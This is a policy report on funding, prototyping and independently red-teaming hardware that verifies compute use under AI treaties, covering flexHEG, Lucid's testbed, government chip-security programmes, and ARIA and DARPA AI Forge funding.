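*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, forecast that a "consolidated R&D effort" could demonstrate compelling prototypes of chips with built-in guarantees by the end of 2025. The memo has nearly the same title as the longer report by Petrie and colleagues.

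This ambitious target required checks that nobody could bypass, even with sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. The memo rates the readiness of the separate mechanisms from 2 to 6 on a nine-point engineering scale and sets a goal of 7 or higher for all of them. Level 7 usually means a prototype working in its real environment, which is close to a pilot.

Nobody had publicly demonstrated such a chip by the deadline. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". By the end of that year, the field had detailed paper designs, an early add-on that measured power from outside the chip, and software for comparing reruns. In 2026, researchers added the power measurements at Amodo and the design for a network gateway, and Amodo was working on its pilot. Nearly all of the 2026 work concerns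 equipment around the chip, so it does little to advance the guarantee processor. A company could have a better prototype that it has not made public.

The missed date is only weak evidence against flexHEG, because nobody paid for the consolidated effort. The named grants came to about half of Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate for a serious attempt. The main round's awards were due at the end of December 2024, which left teams only twelve months.

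Testing the forecast for the network gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would cost much less, since a modest grant could pay a small team for a few months.

### Grant, contract, investment or non-profit

Amodo's 2024 grant came from a round for flexHEG prototypes, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its purpose as "general support". Amodo's pilot now uses taps and recomputation, the main alternative to flexHEG. This was probably a good change, since taps and recomputation can be retrofitted and are easier to build first.

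| Way to pay | What the funder gets | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Freedom for the team to follow the evidence | Early work, when nobody knows which design will succeed | No finished device, or no published results |
| Contract with milestones | A specific test by a specific date | A device with a clear specification, such as a network tap | A team that builds only to pass the test |
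| Venture investment | A company that can hire and manufacture | Parts with paying customers, such as location checks | A product that drifts towards those customers |
| Non-profit | A team that can put open designs ahead of sales | Shared test equipment and open designs | Dependence on a few donors |

The gateway suits a contract because its requirements are fairly clear. Suppose four engineers, at $200,000 a year each with overheads, worked on it for six months. Salaries would come to $400,000, which the funder could pay in four equal parts:

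1. when engineers acting for a host and for a verifier have both reviewed the design
2. when the device hashes all traffic on a 100-gigabit link for a full day without losing a packet
3. when the host's own equipment, reading a copy of the signal, reproduces every hash
4. when an outside team has attacked the device and published what it found

The last payment should not depend on the device surviving, or the builder would have a reason to prefer weak attackers.

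The difficulty of the second milestone depends partly on packet size. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link can carry about 8 million full-size packets a second, but nearly 150 million of the smallest ones. Each packet needs its own header cleaned, so small packets are the harder test. They are also more realistic for a chatbot, because the usual streaming format often sends each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. The funder should therefore choose the traffic and keep it secret until the day of the test.

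A contract would suit the guarantee processor less well, because nobody can yet specify a design that a state couldn't defeat. A series of small grants, each for one risky component, would waste less money if the design failed. Venture investors are also unlikely to fund the processor, because its main customer would exist only if there were a treaty, and there isn't one.

Non-profits have helped differently, by producing data that others can use. Fellows or academics ran the two H200 studies, and both teams released their recordings. A funder could pay a university or charity to maintain a similar test bench with several chip types. That would help every builder and make their results easier to compare.

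### Customers who need something slightly different

Companies and governments already want parts of this equipment. AI developers want to prove which model is running, and *AViD Workshop 2026* links this to their fear of insider tampering. Exporters want to know whether chips have reached a banned country, and some cloud customers want proof that their data stay in a particular jurisdiction.

Country-level location is often enough for export control. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports, citing Reuters, that Nvidia's software can indicate which country a chip is in. But a treaty verifier who already knew the chips were in China would want to know whether they were still in the declared data centre or had moved to a secret one 50 kilometres away. A startup could sell an excellent export-control product without ever solving that problem. It would also have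 to compete with Nvidia's own tool.

A company that buys a tamper-resistant enclosure wants to keep thieves away from its model, so the alarm goes to the company. Under a treaty, the company's own government may be the attacker, so the alarm has to reach a foreign verifier, who must be confident that the owner did not suppress it. The host must also be confident that the alarm line carries nothing else. A firm can satisfy its commercial customers without providing either assurance.

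Commercial buyers are also usually willing to trust a vendor's keys and closed firmware. Opening the design to rival governments would take the vendor time and perhaps reduce its advantage over competitors. A treaty funder could pay for just the additions a treaty needs, such as the second alarm channel or the right for outsiders to inspect and rebuild the firmware. This would be much cheaper than paying for a whole product, but the funder has to get involved before the company finalizes its design.

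Builders would also benefit from clearer instructions about which claims their tools should verify. Some tools work for only one claim, so Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims they most want to verify. Until one of them answers, paying customers will probably decide which claims builders work on.

### What to ask before believing a prototype claim

A funder should first ask which parts exist today, because "prototype" can mean a plan, a simulation or a working device, and a company's description of its product may mix them. The funder should then ask to visit, bring a workload the team has not seen and watch the system process it. Afterward, the team should hand over the raw recordings and the code, as Kimpson did for the power monitor.

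Kimpson's false-alarm test covered 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for about 8.4 of them. The monitor raised no false alarms during the remaining 28 minutes or so, when the chip was generating text. That result is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. A funder should ask for a longer test, with at least several days of ordinary work, including software updates and busy periods.

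It also helps to ask how the team knows that its detector is working when it raises no alarms. Kimpson found that a monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training when 18 five-second samples of training were added to the 340 samples used to set its alarm threshold. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test with an obvious violation would not have revealed the fault. The team should show that its system catches the most subtle cheating it claims to detect, on a day and a machine not used for calibration.

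Other questions depend on the device:

- For a network tap, which cables does it cover, and does it record everything or a sample? Baker and colleagues note that taps between servers are easier to install than taps on a chip's own links but may show less. At 100 gigabytes per second, full recordings would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.
- For recomputation, how often does an honest rerun fail to match, and did the host's claimed answer stay hidden from the machine doing the rerun?
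- For an enclosure, how many units did outsiders try to open, how many attempts left no trace, and can it cool a chip running at full power for weeks?
- For location, how large was the error in kilometres when the operator deliberately delayed the replies?
- For power telemetry, who controlled the sensor, and did it measure all the chip's power? Kimpson's probe missed the current that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board.

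A team with a real prototype should already have most of these numbers, including some unfavorable ones. If it has none, the funder can still pay for the work, but as a paper design with a budget for building the first device.

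## Getting prototypes attacked by independent testers

A demonstration shows that a device works when nobody is trying to defeat it, but gives little evidence of how it would perform against a treaty host that is trying to. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, for example, did much worse against attackers who had studied it.

Builders are the wrong people to write the test. They tend to test for the attacks they considered when designing the device, so the test will probably omit any danger they overlooked. They also have a financial reason to prefer an easy test.

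### DARPA's bounty on secure processors

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large independent test of secure hardware from July to October 2020. The test, called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), was a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find. The targets were experimental processors designed to stop software from exploiting common hardware weaknesses. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten vulnerabilities, seven critical and three of high severity. According to DARPA's *FETT BUG BOUNTY*, the security company Synack supplied researchers it had already vetted, and others could qualify to join.

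The average participant therefore spent about 22 hours, and each flaw took about 1,300 hours to find. At $100 an hour, all the work would have cost $1.3 million, slightly more than Amodo's flexHEG grant, although a bounty pays only for results.

FETT also offers some evidence that builders should not choose the targets. DARPA gave the attackers programs with deliberate weaknesses to exploit, and also challenged them to write any vulnerable program that would disprove the designers' security claims. Most of the bug reports came from this open challenge, so a test limited to the supplied programs would probably have missed those bugs.

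Most of the critical flaws came from how the hardware, firmware and operating system worked together. Verification systems also rely on several parts working together, such as a network tap, the computer that stores its records and the software that checks them. Testing each part separately could therefore miss the most serious flaws.

DARPA concluded that the bounty had proved the value of the designs. That is reasonable for attacks through software, but the testers worked remotely on about 980 processors emulated in Amazon's cloud. They could not open a case, probe a wire or interfere with the power supply, as a treaty host could.

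The research teams fixed four of the flaws during the bounty (three, according to a separate DARPA summary), and the testers confirmed that the repairs worked. Retesting is worth copying because a repair can fail or create a new weakness. DARPA (2021) also released the remote-testing platform as open source that June. A team with an early guarantee processor might be able to use it before paying a factory to make a chip, though software that old would need updating.

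### Competitions with planted flaws

Intel and two universities, Texas A&M and the Technical University of Darmstadt, have run the chip-hacking competition Hack@DAC since 2018. The Darmstadt group describes it as the world's largest competition of its kind in a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The competition is named after the Design Automation Conference (DAC), which reports several hundred contestants so far.

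*Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025) describes how the competition's organisers take an open-source chip design, add security features typical of commercial chips, and plant flaws modelled on real ones. Teams then have two months to find the flaws remotely, and the best go on to a 48-hour final with professional design tools. The judges, who work at Intel, assess whether each reported flaw is real, how much damage it could do, and whether the proposed repair is practical.

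Because the teams can read the whole design, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) call this an open-box test in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*. In a closed-box test, testers get a finished device and attack it from outside. Closed-box tests are more realistic for physical attacks, but the testers may break a device without learning which design error let them in. Verification hardware needs both kinds of test, since a rival government would want to examine the design and confirm that the finished device matches it.

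A third party can measure how good the testers are by planting flaws for them to find. Suppose it plants ten flaws in a network gateway, and the testers find eight of them along with four accidental ones. If accidental flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the accidental flaws too, so roughly one remains. If accidental flaws are harder to find, that estimate is too low.

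Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018) reported in *When a Patch is Not Enough* that some of the planted flaws in the 2018 competition went undetected by all 54 teams, which had searched for 12 weeks. They then built a working attack from one of these undetected flaws, using only software. Flaws that depended on several parts of the chip interacting were especially hard to detect. A red-team report that lists no flaws is therefore weak evidence that none exist, even after a long search by many people.

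Many early entrants in the competitions were specialists who examined only the part of the chip they knew best. Kanuparthi and Khattri report that teams with a wider mix of skills generally did better. Since 2021 the target has been based on OpenTitan, one of the two designs that Petrie and colleagues recommended for flexHEG's guarantee processor. A flexHEG developer could therefore recruit testers who already know the design.

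By 2025 most of the competing research teams had trained their own language models to help. Paria and colleagues report a flaw suggested by a language model only after confirming it by simulation or mathematical proof. AI has also made attackers stronger. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. FETT's results from 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how well its processors would resist attack today, and a red team without good AI tools would be weaker than a treaty host.

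### Lucid's testbed in Europe

Lucid's planned testbed appears to be the most developed public attempt to have outsiders attack a complete AI verification system. Amodo's own pilot is based on recomputation, and Amodo's status report lists red-teaming of that method as not yet started.

Lucid Computing plans to retrofit two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that it does not name. The institute runs computing clusters for domestic users, and the servers will handle live work during the tests. The first version of the system has to support three claims:

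- Where the chips run. A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and gives the server a protected identity, which auditors can match to its physical location.
- How the host uses them. The host signs a list of its jobs, and a separate device inside the cluster compares the list with power and network readings.
- Which model is loaded. The processors and AI chips show this by attestation.

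A special network card records measurements of the traffic without keeping its contents. After each check, the comparison device issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so the host cannot remove a bad result unnoticed.

Lucid builds the system and repairs its flaws, while the institute decides how to attack it, using a test plan that Lucid will not see in advance. The attacks will include replacing firmware, forging attestation or power readings, hiding data in network traffic, overloading the system and physically tampering with it. The two sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

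Lucid has set four acceptance targets:

- an error of at most 10% when it estimates an H100's computation from its power use
- detection of any unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detection of network traffic above the approved limit
- repair of every flaw that the testers find and rate as high or critical

A 10% error on 16 chips equals the work of 1.6 chips, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it could hide the work of 10,000. Random errors on individual chips would mostly cancel out, but a host would look for a consistent error to exploit. Lucid will measure the error against standard benchmarks, so meeting the target would not show how much computation a host could hide by forging the readings.

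The two detection targets give no minimum success rate or maximum number of false alarms. The repair target is easier to meet if the red team is weak, because Lucid does not have to repair flaws that nobody finds. The usual severity scale also gives lower scores to attacks that require physical access, which a treaty host always has. A more useful target would limit how much undeclared computation the red team could complete before triggering an alarm.

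The institute's control of the test plan is a strength, although Lucid still chose the design and set the targets. An institute with live users may also be reluctant to let testers damage its servers. A funder could solve this by paying for spare servers.

Lucid Computing acknowledges the project's limits and says the result will not be fit for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts would be handling the number of devices on the data path and proving that installers had fitted them correctly. Like any retrofit, the system cannot cover undeclared chips. The testers can measure and limit accidental leaks through signals such as power use, but Lucid does not expect to eliminate them.

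No test results appear to be public as of early December 2026. If the 18-month project began in the summer, when Amodo wrote about the testbed, it will end around the start of 2028. Lucid also intends to build recomputation systems for its partners' clusters and have testers attack those systems.

Teams that want to try a device sooner may be able to use another Lucid site, in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, qualified researchers can use the site for free if they commit to publishing their results. The site has one cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips, so it suits early tests of taps, power sensors and access controls better than tests of a whole system.

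### Finding stronger opponents

Baker and colleagues suggest drawing red teams from companies, intelligence agencies, and a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An open competition like Hack@DAC is another possibility. These groups differ in which flaws they could find and in who would trust their findings.

| Tester | What it could find | What it might miss | Who would believe the result |
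|---|---|---|---|
| Hired company or institute | Flaws in the whole installed system, including physical ones if the contract allows | Attacks that need a state's resources | The funder and commercial customers |
| Open competition | Many kinds of design and software flaws | Physical attacks, unless each team gets a device | Outside experts, and governments whose own specialists took part |
| Standards-body contest | Weaknesses in competing designs, under the same rules | Tampering at the factory and poor installation | Companies and allied governments, and rivals if their experts helped to set the rules |
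| Intelligence agency | Attacks that use secret methods and expensive laboratories | Less than the others, but it may not report everything | Its own government |

Among possible testers, an intelligence agency would most resemble the opponent that a treaty verifier would face, but its results would be the hardest to share. A rival government would also suspect the agency of keeping its best attack for later use. In an open competition, the rival's own specialists could look for flaws and publish them. The 2018 Hack@DAC competition drew teams from around the world, so a similar event could give Chinese engineers an early chance to examine equipment developed in the United States and Britain.

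A standards contest is slower but allows direct comparison between designs. NIST chose the encryption standard AES this way. Cryptographers from several countries attacked one another's entries, and a Belgian design won. A contest for verification hardware would cost more because entrants would have to supply physical devices for others to break.

A small programme can start by inviting criticism of the design on paper, as Cankaya did before any laboratory test of the retrofit. It could then hire a company to attack the first working device, and hold an open competition once the design is stable enough for many teams to study. Agencies on both sides would probably want to run their own tests before accepting the equipment, whatever earlier tests found.

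### How to judge a red-team report

The following questions should help a funder to tell a serious attack from a brief inspection:

- What was in scope? The testers should have attacked the complete system and chosen their own methods. The report should list every type of attack that the rules excluded. It should also cover both sides' interests, with some testers acting as a host that hides work and others as a verifier that tries to steal the host's secrets.
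- How much time did they have? Total hours can mislead, as FETT's average of 22 hours per person shows. The report should say how long the most skilled testers worked, whether they had time to build their own tools, and whether they retested the repairs.
- What could they access? Testers who had only a remote connection, or who never saw the design, faced a harder task than a treaty host would.
- What could they afford? The budget determines how many devices they could destroy. If testers try 20 times to open an enclosure without leaving a trace and fail every time, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attempt, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the methods they used. The funder should also check who paid them and whether their fee depended on the outcome.
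- Who controlled publication? The builder can reasonably ask for a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a flaw before the testers describe it in public. It should not be able to block the report or remove failed tests from it.

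## Building on government hardware-security research

Governments funded chips that resist hacking and tampering long before anyone proposed verifying an AI treaty. Much of that work is public, and reusing it could save a verification project years. But most of it protects a machine's owner from outsiders, and under a treaty the owner is the host, the party most likely to attack the verification equipment.

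The older research is therefore more useful to the host than to the verifier. Most of these programmes set out to protect owners from outsiders, which is the problem a host faces when it lets a foreign device into its data centre. The verifier, by contrast, has to protect a device in its opponent's building.

### The attackers these programmes had in mind

| Programme | Began | Attacker | Possible use in verification |
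|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips, then RAVEN | 2011 | A foreign chip factory | Comparing finished chips with their design |
| DARPA's SHIELD | 2014 | Counterfeiters | Identity tags for declared chips |
| DARPA's SSITH | 2017 | Hackers working through software | Processors for taps and gateways |
| DARPA's GAPS | 2019 | Anyone trying to extract sensitive data | Limits on what reaches the verifier |
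| DARPA's AISS | 2019 | Thieves, counterfeiters and saboteurs | Standard defences for a guarantee processor |
| Britain's Digital Security by Design | 2019 | Hackers exploiting memory errors | Separating a device's keys from its other software |
| Europe's HYDRANOS | 2020s | Software that exploits flaws in hardware | Repairs to chips already in use |

SSITH and the British programme would help protect devices that read the host's traffic. A gateway has to process packets that the host has written, so an obvious attack is to send a malformed packet that makes its software misbehave. Through SSITH, DARPA paid universities and companies to design processors on which such attacks fail, and it later tested them in its FETT bug bounty. The University of Michigan received $3.6 million for a processor called Morpheus, which re-encrypts key details of a running program about 20 times a second, so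 whatever an attacker learns about them is soon out of date.

The British programme built on CHERI, a design that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010 with DARPA money. CHERI changes how a processor handles pointers, the numbers that tell a program where to find something in memory. Each pointer also records how much memory it covers and what the program may do there, and software cannot forge one. If a program tries to read past the end of its own data, the processor stops it. Developers can use these pointers to divide a program into compartments, so that a hacker who took over a gateway's packet reader still could not reach the verifier's signing key.

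Britain put £70 million of public money into Digital Security by Design, and industry promised another £117 million. The chip designer Arm released its CHERI-based Morello test boards in January 2022, about 12 years after research on CHERI began. A verification programme that needs results this decade should therefore start from CHERI or another existing design.

GAPS is the closest match to the gateway in Cankaya's retrofit. DARPA wanted hardware that physically separates sensitive data from the rest of a system, and tools for stating which data may cross the boundary. A host could use such an interface to make sure that only hashes reach the verifier. The verifier, though, worries that the host will smuggle data out of the servers. It could not rely on an interface that the host had configured, so each side would still need its own equipment.

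SHIELD aimed to produce a tag chip about 100 micrometres across that would cost less than a cent and that a manufacturer could hide inside another component's packaging. An inspector would hold a probe against the component to power the tag and send it a challenge, and a remote server would check the encrypted reply. At that price, tags for a million AI chips would cost less than $10,000. But a valid reply shows only that the tag is genuine, not that it is still on its original chip. A state might spend months learning to move a tag from one chip to another, even if a counterfeiter would give up because the fakes would lose money. The two governments would also have to agree on who runs the server.

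IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to make chips safely in untrusted factories through its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. A foreign factory made the transistors and an American one added most of the wiring, so the foreign factory never saw the whole circuit. This protects the designer's secrets, but a treaty verifier needs to confirm that a finished chip matches a design both sides have read.

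RAVEN, a later IARPA programme, is more relevant to that. It aimed to image every layer of one square centimetre of a modern chip within 25 days. At that rate, a small guarantee processor of 25 square millimetres would take about six days, while an H100, at roughly eight square centimetres, would take more than six months. Imaging this detailed usually destroys the chip, so inspectors could check only a sample. They could also miss tampering that changes only the silicon's chemical treatment.

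AISS dealt with an earlier stage, chip design. In 2020 DARPA chose teams led by Synopsys and Northrop Grumman to develop software that adds defences to a chip automatically and shows the designer how they affect its speed, area and power use. This could help a small team without a specialist in, say, side channels (leaks through signals such as power use). A rival government would still want to inspect the resulting design, and it might distrust the tool that produced it.

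HYDRANOS is a European Research Council project at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to CORDIS, the researchers plan to put reconfigurable security circuits inside chips, because ordinary hardware is difficult or impossible to patch after manufacture. They also plan to develop better tools for finding flaws during design and to demonstrate their results on open-source hardware. Reconfigurable circuits would partly answer Cankaya's objection that a flaw in flexHEG's silicon would be permanent. But attackers could try to reconfigure the circuits too, so several governments would have to sign every change, as Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG's rules.

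### How much of a foundation this is

None of these programmes planned for an attacker that lawfully owns the building, has years alone with the equipment and may have the chip maker's help. SHIELD and the IARPA programmes did treat part of the supply chain as untrusted. In every case, however, the US government or its contractor could decide alone whether the result was good enough, whereas a treaty needs two governments to agree that the same device is good enough.

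Makers of games consoles and pay-television cards have more experience of treating a device's owner as the attacker. However, they mostly defend against pirates and hobbyists, and a treaty might not survive the level of cheating that these companies can tolerate.

Government research is therefore a good source of parts. A project could put a CHERI processor in its gateway and use design tools like those from AISS. It would have to pay for the rest itself: the enclosure, a way to prove that the device was installed correctly, and tests by people who are allowed to physically break it.

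### What ARIA funds now

ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG reports, does not appear to have gone on to fund building the hardware. Its closest programme has £59 million and aims to use fleets of AI agents to "model and verify" critical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Verifying a system there means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and none of the programme's funding calls so far has been for treaty equipment. The programme has also changed direction, with ARIA cancelling a plan to give £18 million to one non-profit for machine-learning research.

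ARIA's current offer is *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals dated 20 May 2026. ARIA set aside £20 million (about $26 million) for it, more than five times the value of all grants to named flexHEG projects combined. It expected to fund three to six building teams at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent red team at £2 million to £3 million.

The building teams write security-critical software and computer-checkable proofs that it has certain properties. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one for the red team to attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which allows about eight cycles.

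Proofs of this kind used to take too much work to be practical for most software. ARIA cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At the same rate, 3,000 lines of gateway software would take almost nine person-years. ARIA is betting that AI will reduce the work required. In a 2025 test that it cites, AI models given only a specification wrote programs and proved that they met it in 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. Models have become much better at formal proof since then.

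This approach is particularly attractive to rival governments because a small, simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. American and Chinese engineers could each write their own checker and run it on the same gateway software, without trusting the other side or the AI.

The call excludes physical side channels and supply-chain compromise, although a treaty host could use both. Its red team has only one week per cycle to attack every team's system, but it can watch the teams work beforehand. Despite these limits, a verification group could reasonably apply. ARIA is interested in targets such as network perimeters and the software that runs AI models, and it kept accepting applications from building teams after the July deadline. The grant could pay for the gateway's software, and another funder could pay for the device and its enclosure.

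### AI Forge: public money for research on models

In June 2026 DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge, a programme of university research for national security. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates advanced AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges on understanding AI models, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack, but none is about finding out what a rival's chips are doing.

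The most relevant challenge concerns provenance, a verifiable record of an AI system from training to use. DARPA wants operators to be able to answer "What exactly is running?" and suggests signed records and reproducible training as ways to do so. Reproducible training would help verify a treaty because a verifier could repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results. But DARPA has in mind a military user checking its own system, so a project could succeed without accounting for an operator who lies.

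DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes grants of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. Participants would share their results, preferably under open-source licences. The leading researchers would probably have to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many of the Oxford lab's members and all Chinese scientists working in China.

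DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the request. In August the programme's online portal, hosted by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. A second set of challenges, also on GovSignals, adds a heading for AI assurance. That heading covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and deciding whether to keep trusting a system as conditions change, so it does not fill the gap either.

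### The employees' request and what followed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. They worry that AI systems may soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

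SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number passed 1,300 within weeks. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Rooprai reported for Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic were sympathetic. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

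The signatories wanted government help because, they said, competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. That reason connects their statement to verification, although they did not ask for a pause and the statement does not mention chips, a budget or an agency. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed the statement, also wanted the labs to start designing ways to do this without waiting for the government.

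As of early December 2026, no public budget, agency assignment or bill specifically for research on verifying AI agreements appears to have followed, in Washington, London or Brussels. Secret programmes could exist, and spending by the Chinese government would be harder to see from outside. Several American measures come close:

- A bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. That was a month before the statement. A permanent CAISI could run verification research, but it would need both the instruction and the money.
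- The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress when IFP reviewed it in August, would require AI chips to support location checks. It is a measure against smuggling.
- The US call for proposals on AI supply chains, worth up to $50 million, is the closest to a hardware budget, but a winning system might never face a government that wants to cheat.
- Leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could become early users of verification tools, though they will examine companies that have agreed to cooperate.

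Binding rules made less progress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised that month to go more slowly, and that OpenAI paused training of its strongest models. A rival that wanted to confirm such a pause would have no finished verification hardware to use.

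### The proposal for a public programme

The most specific plan, which predates the statement, is in Ammann and Dalrymple's essay for IFP. They propose spending about $30 million over three years on a flexHEG prototype that would have to work in a realistic environment. Industry would then develop it into a product from open specifications. They doubt that industry would start the work itself, because no company has the right combination of skills and incentives. They also reject scattered academic grants as too slow and too far removed from the latest AI hardware.

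They suggest two ways to organise the work. A programme modelled on DARPA's would pay several teams to try competing designs. A focused research organisation, usually a non-profit set up to solve one problem in a fixed time, would put everyone on one team and could move faster. Competing teams seem better for the monitoring equipment, since nobody yet knows whether flexHEG or the retrofit will work. A single organisation would suit things every design needs, such as an enclosure or a shared test cluster.

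The budget is plausible but tight. Petrie and Aarne estimated that flexHEG's main parts would take 52 to 92 person-years. At $200,000 a year per engineer, that would cost $10.4 million to $18.4 million, leaving $12 million to $20 million for combining the parts, making chips, buying servers and paying people to attack the hardware. IFP has since estimated that an ideal prototyping cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars, which could use up all of the remainder. The work would also occupy 17 to 31 people full-time for three years, in a field of about 50 people.

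In an August report responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, IFP proposes dividing the work among several bodies. CAISI and the AI industry would lead a consortium that sets goals, makes grants and coordinates the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. DARPA would pay for complete prototypes. IFP cites the precedent of Project Vela, in which DARPA developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. NSF would fund the underlying science, possibly through its X-Labs scheme, which would need no new money from Congress because it already has $1.5 billion to spend over ten years.

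The consortium would also run prizes, which federal law allows agencies to offer with private money. IFP points to ZPrize, an industry-funded contest that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best was 150 times. In a more ambitious contest, teams would each get a small AI cluster and sign mock agreements with each other. A team could win money by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. The contest would provide the independent attacks that most prototypes have lacked, although IFP accepts that no contest could match a determined state.

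### Objections to a government programme

American leadership could make the equipment less acceptable abroad. IFP concedes this and says other governments should ideally take part, or at least be able to observe, but it argues that speed probably matters more. That is reasonable for tools that American companies would use on one another, but much less convincing for a treaty with China, because equipment that Chinese officials refuse to install would be useless however quickly it arrived. An AI Forge project led only by Americans would have the same problem.

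Private money might also make public money unnecessary. IFP says that NSF should save its limited funds for other things if new philanthropy fills the funding gap. So far it has not, since grants to named projects total about a sixth of the $30 million plan. Governments can also offer more than money. A charity cannot order an intelligence agency to attack a prototype, and would struggle to get competing AI companies to share their hardware and plans.

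Timing is a more serious difficulty. A three-year programme that began in early 2027 would end in early 2030, and flexHEG would then need years to spread through the world's data centres. OpenAI's chief executive has said that the company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that is roughly right, the equipment would arrive after the period in which the signatories wanted to use it. This is a reason to fund the retrofit first, with a working gateway due in the first year. As a fallback, IFP proposes that intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign data centres without the host's cooperation, using satellites, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales.

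The plan also relies on industry to finish the product. Without a law or treaty to create customers, a successful prototype could go unused. A public programme could reduce this risk by getting a chip manufacturer or cloud company to agree, before the work starts, to test the prototype in a real data centre.

DARPA could start small without waiting for Congress. It revises AI Forge's challenges every six months, so it could add one on checking an uncooperative operator's computing. One $3 million award would cover a gateway and a small trial of exact reruns for training.

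## Bringing in university hardware-security laboratories

Universities did much of the work in the government chip-security programmes, but few of their laboratories have begun working on verifying AI agreements. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the engineering literature on hardware security "rarely engages with governance applications", and also complained that policy researchers propose on-chip meters and kill switches without asking whether anyone can build them. If Ansari is right about the engineering literature, a funder could recruit from a large pool of experts who have never worked on the problem.

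### What the main conferences publish

The IEEE's *HOST 2026 Program*, for its symposium on hardware security, lists 39 regular papers, and no title mentions AI governance, treaties or the verification of agreements. At least nine are about attacking or protecting AI models and the chips that run them. Others deal with problems that treaty equipment would share. One is about data that survive in flash memory after it is wiped, which matters for proofs of erasure, and another is about formally verifying the firmware behind protected virtual machines.

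IACR's *CHES 2026*, the call for papers of a leading conference on cryptographic hardware, invites work on tamper-resistance, trusted execution and zero-knowledge proofs, but does not mention governance. The call does not show which papers were accepted. Funders can also use its list of reviewers, which includes two researchers from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, which has a flexHEG grant, and others from Tsinghua and Shandong universities. Chinese specialists in this kind of hardware are therefore easy to find, though they may not work on treaties.

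The two general security conferences provide less evidence. At USENIX Security in 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, a way to prove which language model had answered a request. Their stated concern was companies that cheat customers by substituting a smaller model. The AViD workshop ran alongside IEEE Security and Privacy, outside its main programme.

A search of titles and calls can miss a paper that discusses governance only in its text. Still, Ansari seems right that hardware-security researchers rarely present their work as a contribution to governance, though much of what they study is relevant to it.

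### The laboratories that have taken part

The main exception is *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop in August 2024. Six of its ten authors are academic hardware specialists: Vincent Immler of Oregon State, Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State, Kanad Basu of UT Dallas, Ankur Srivastava of Maryland, Shivam Bhasin of Nanyang in Singapore and Stjepan Picek of Radboud in the Netherlands. The paper sets out open questions and reports no experiments. It argues that research cannot wait for governments to choose a policy, because changes to chips take years to reach the market.

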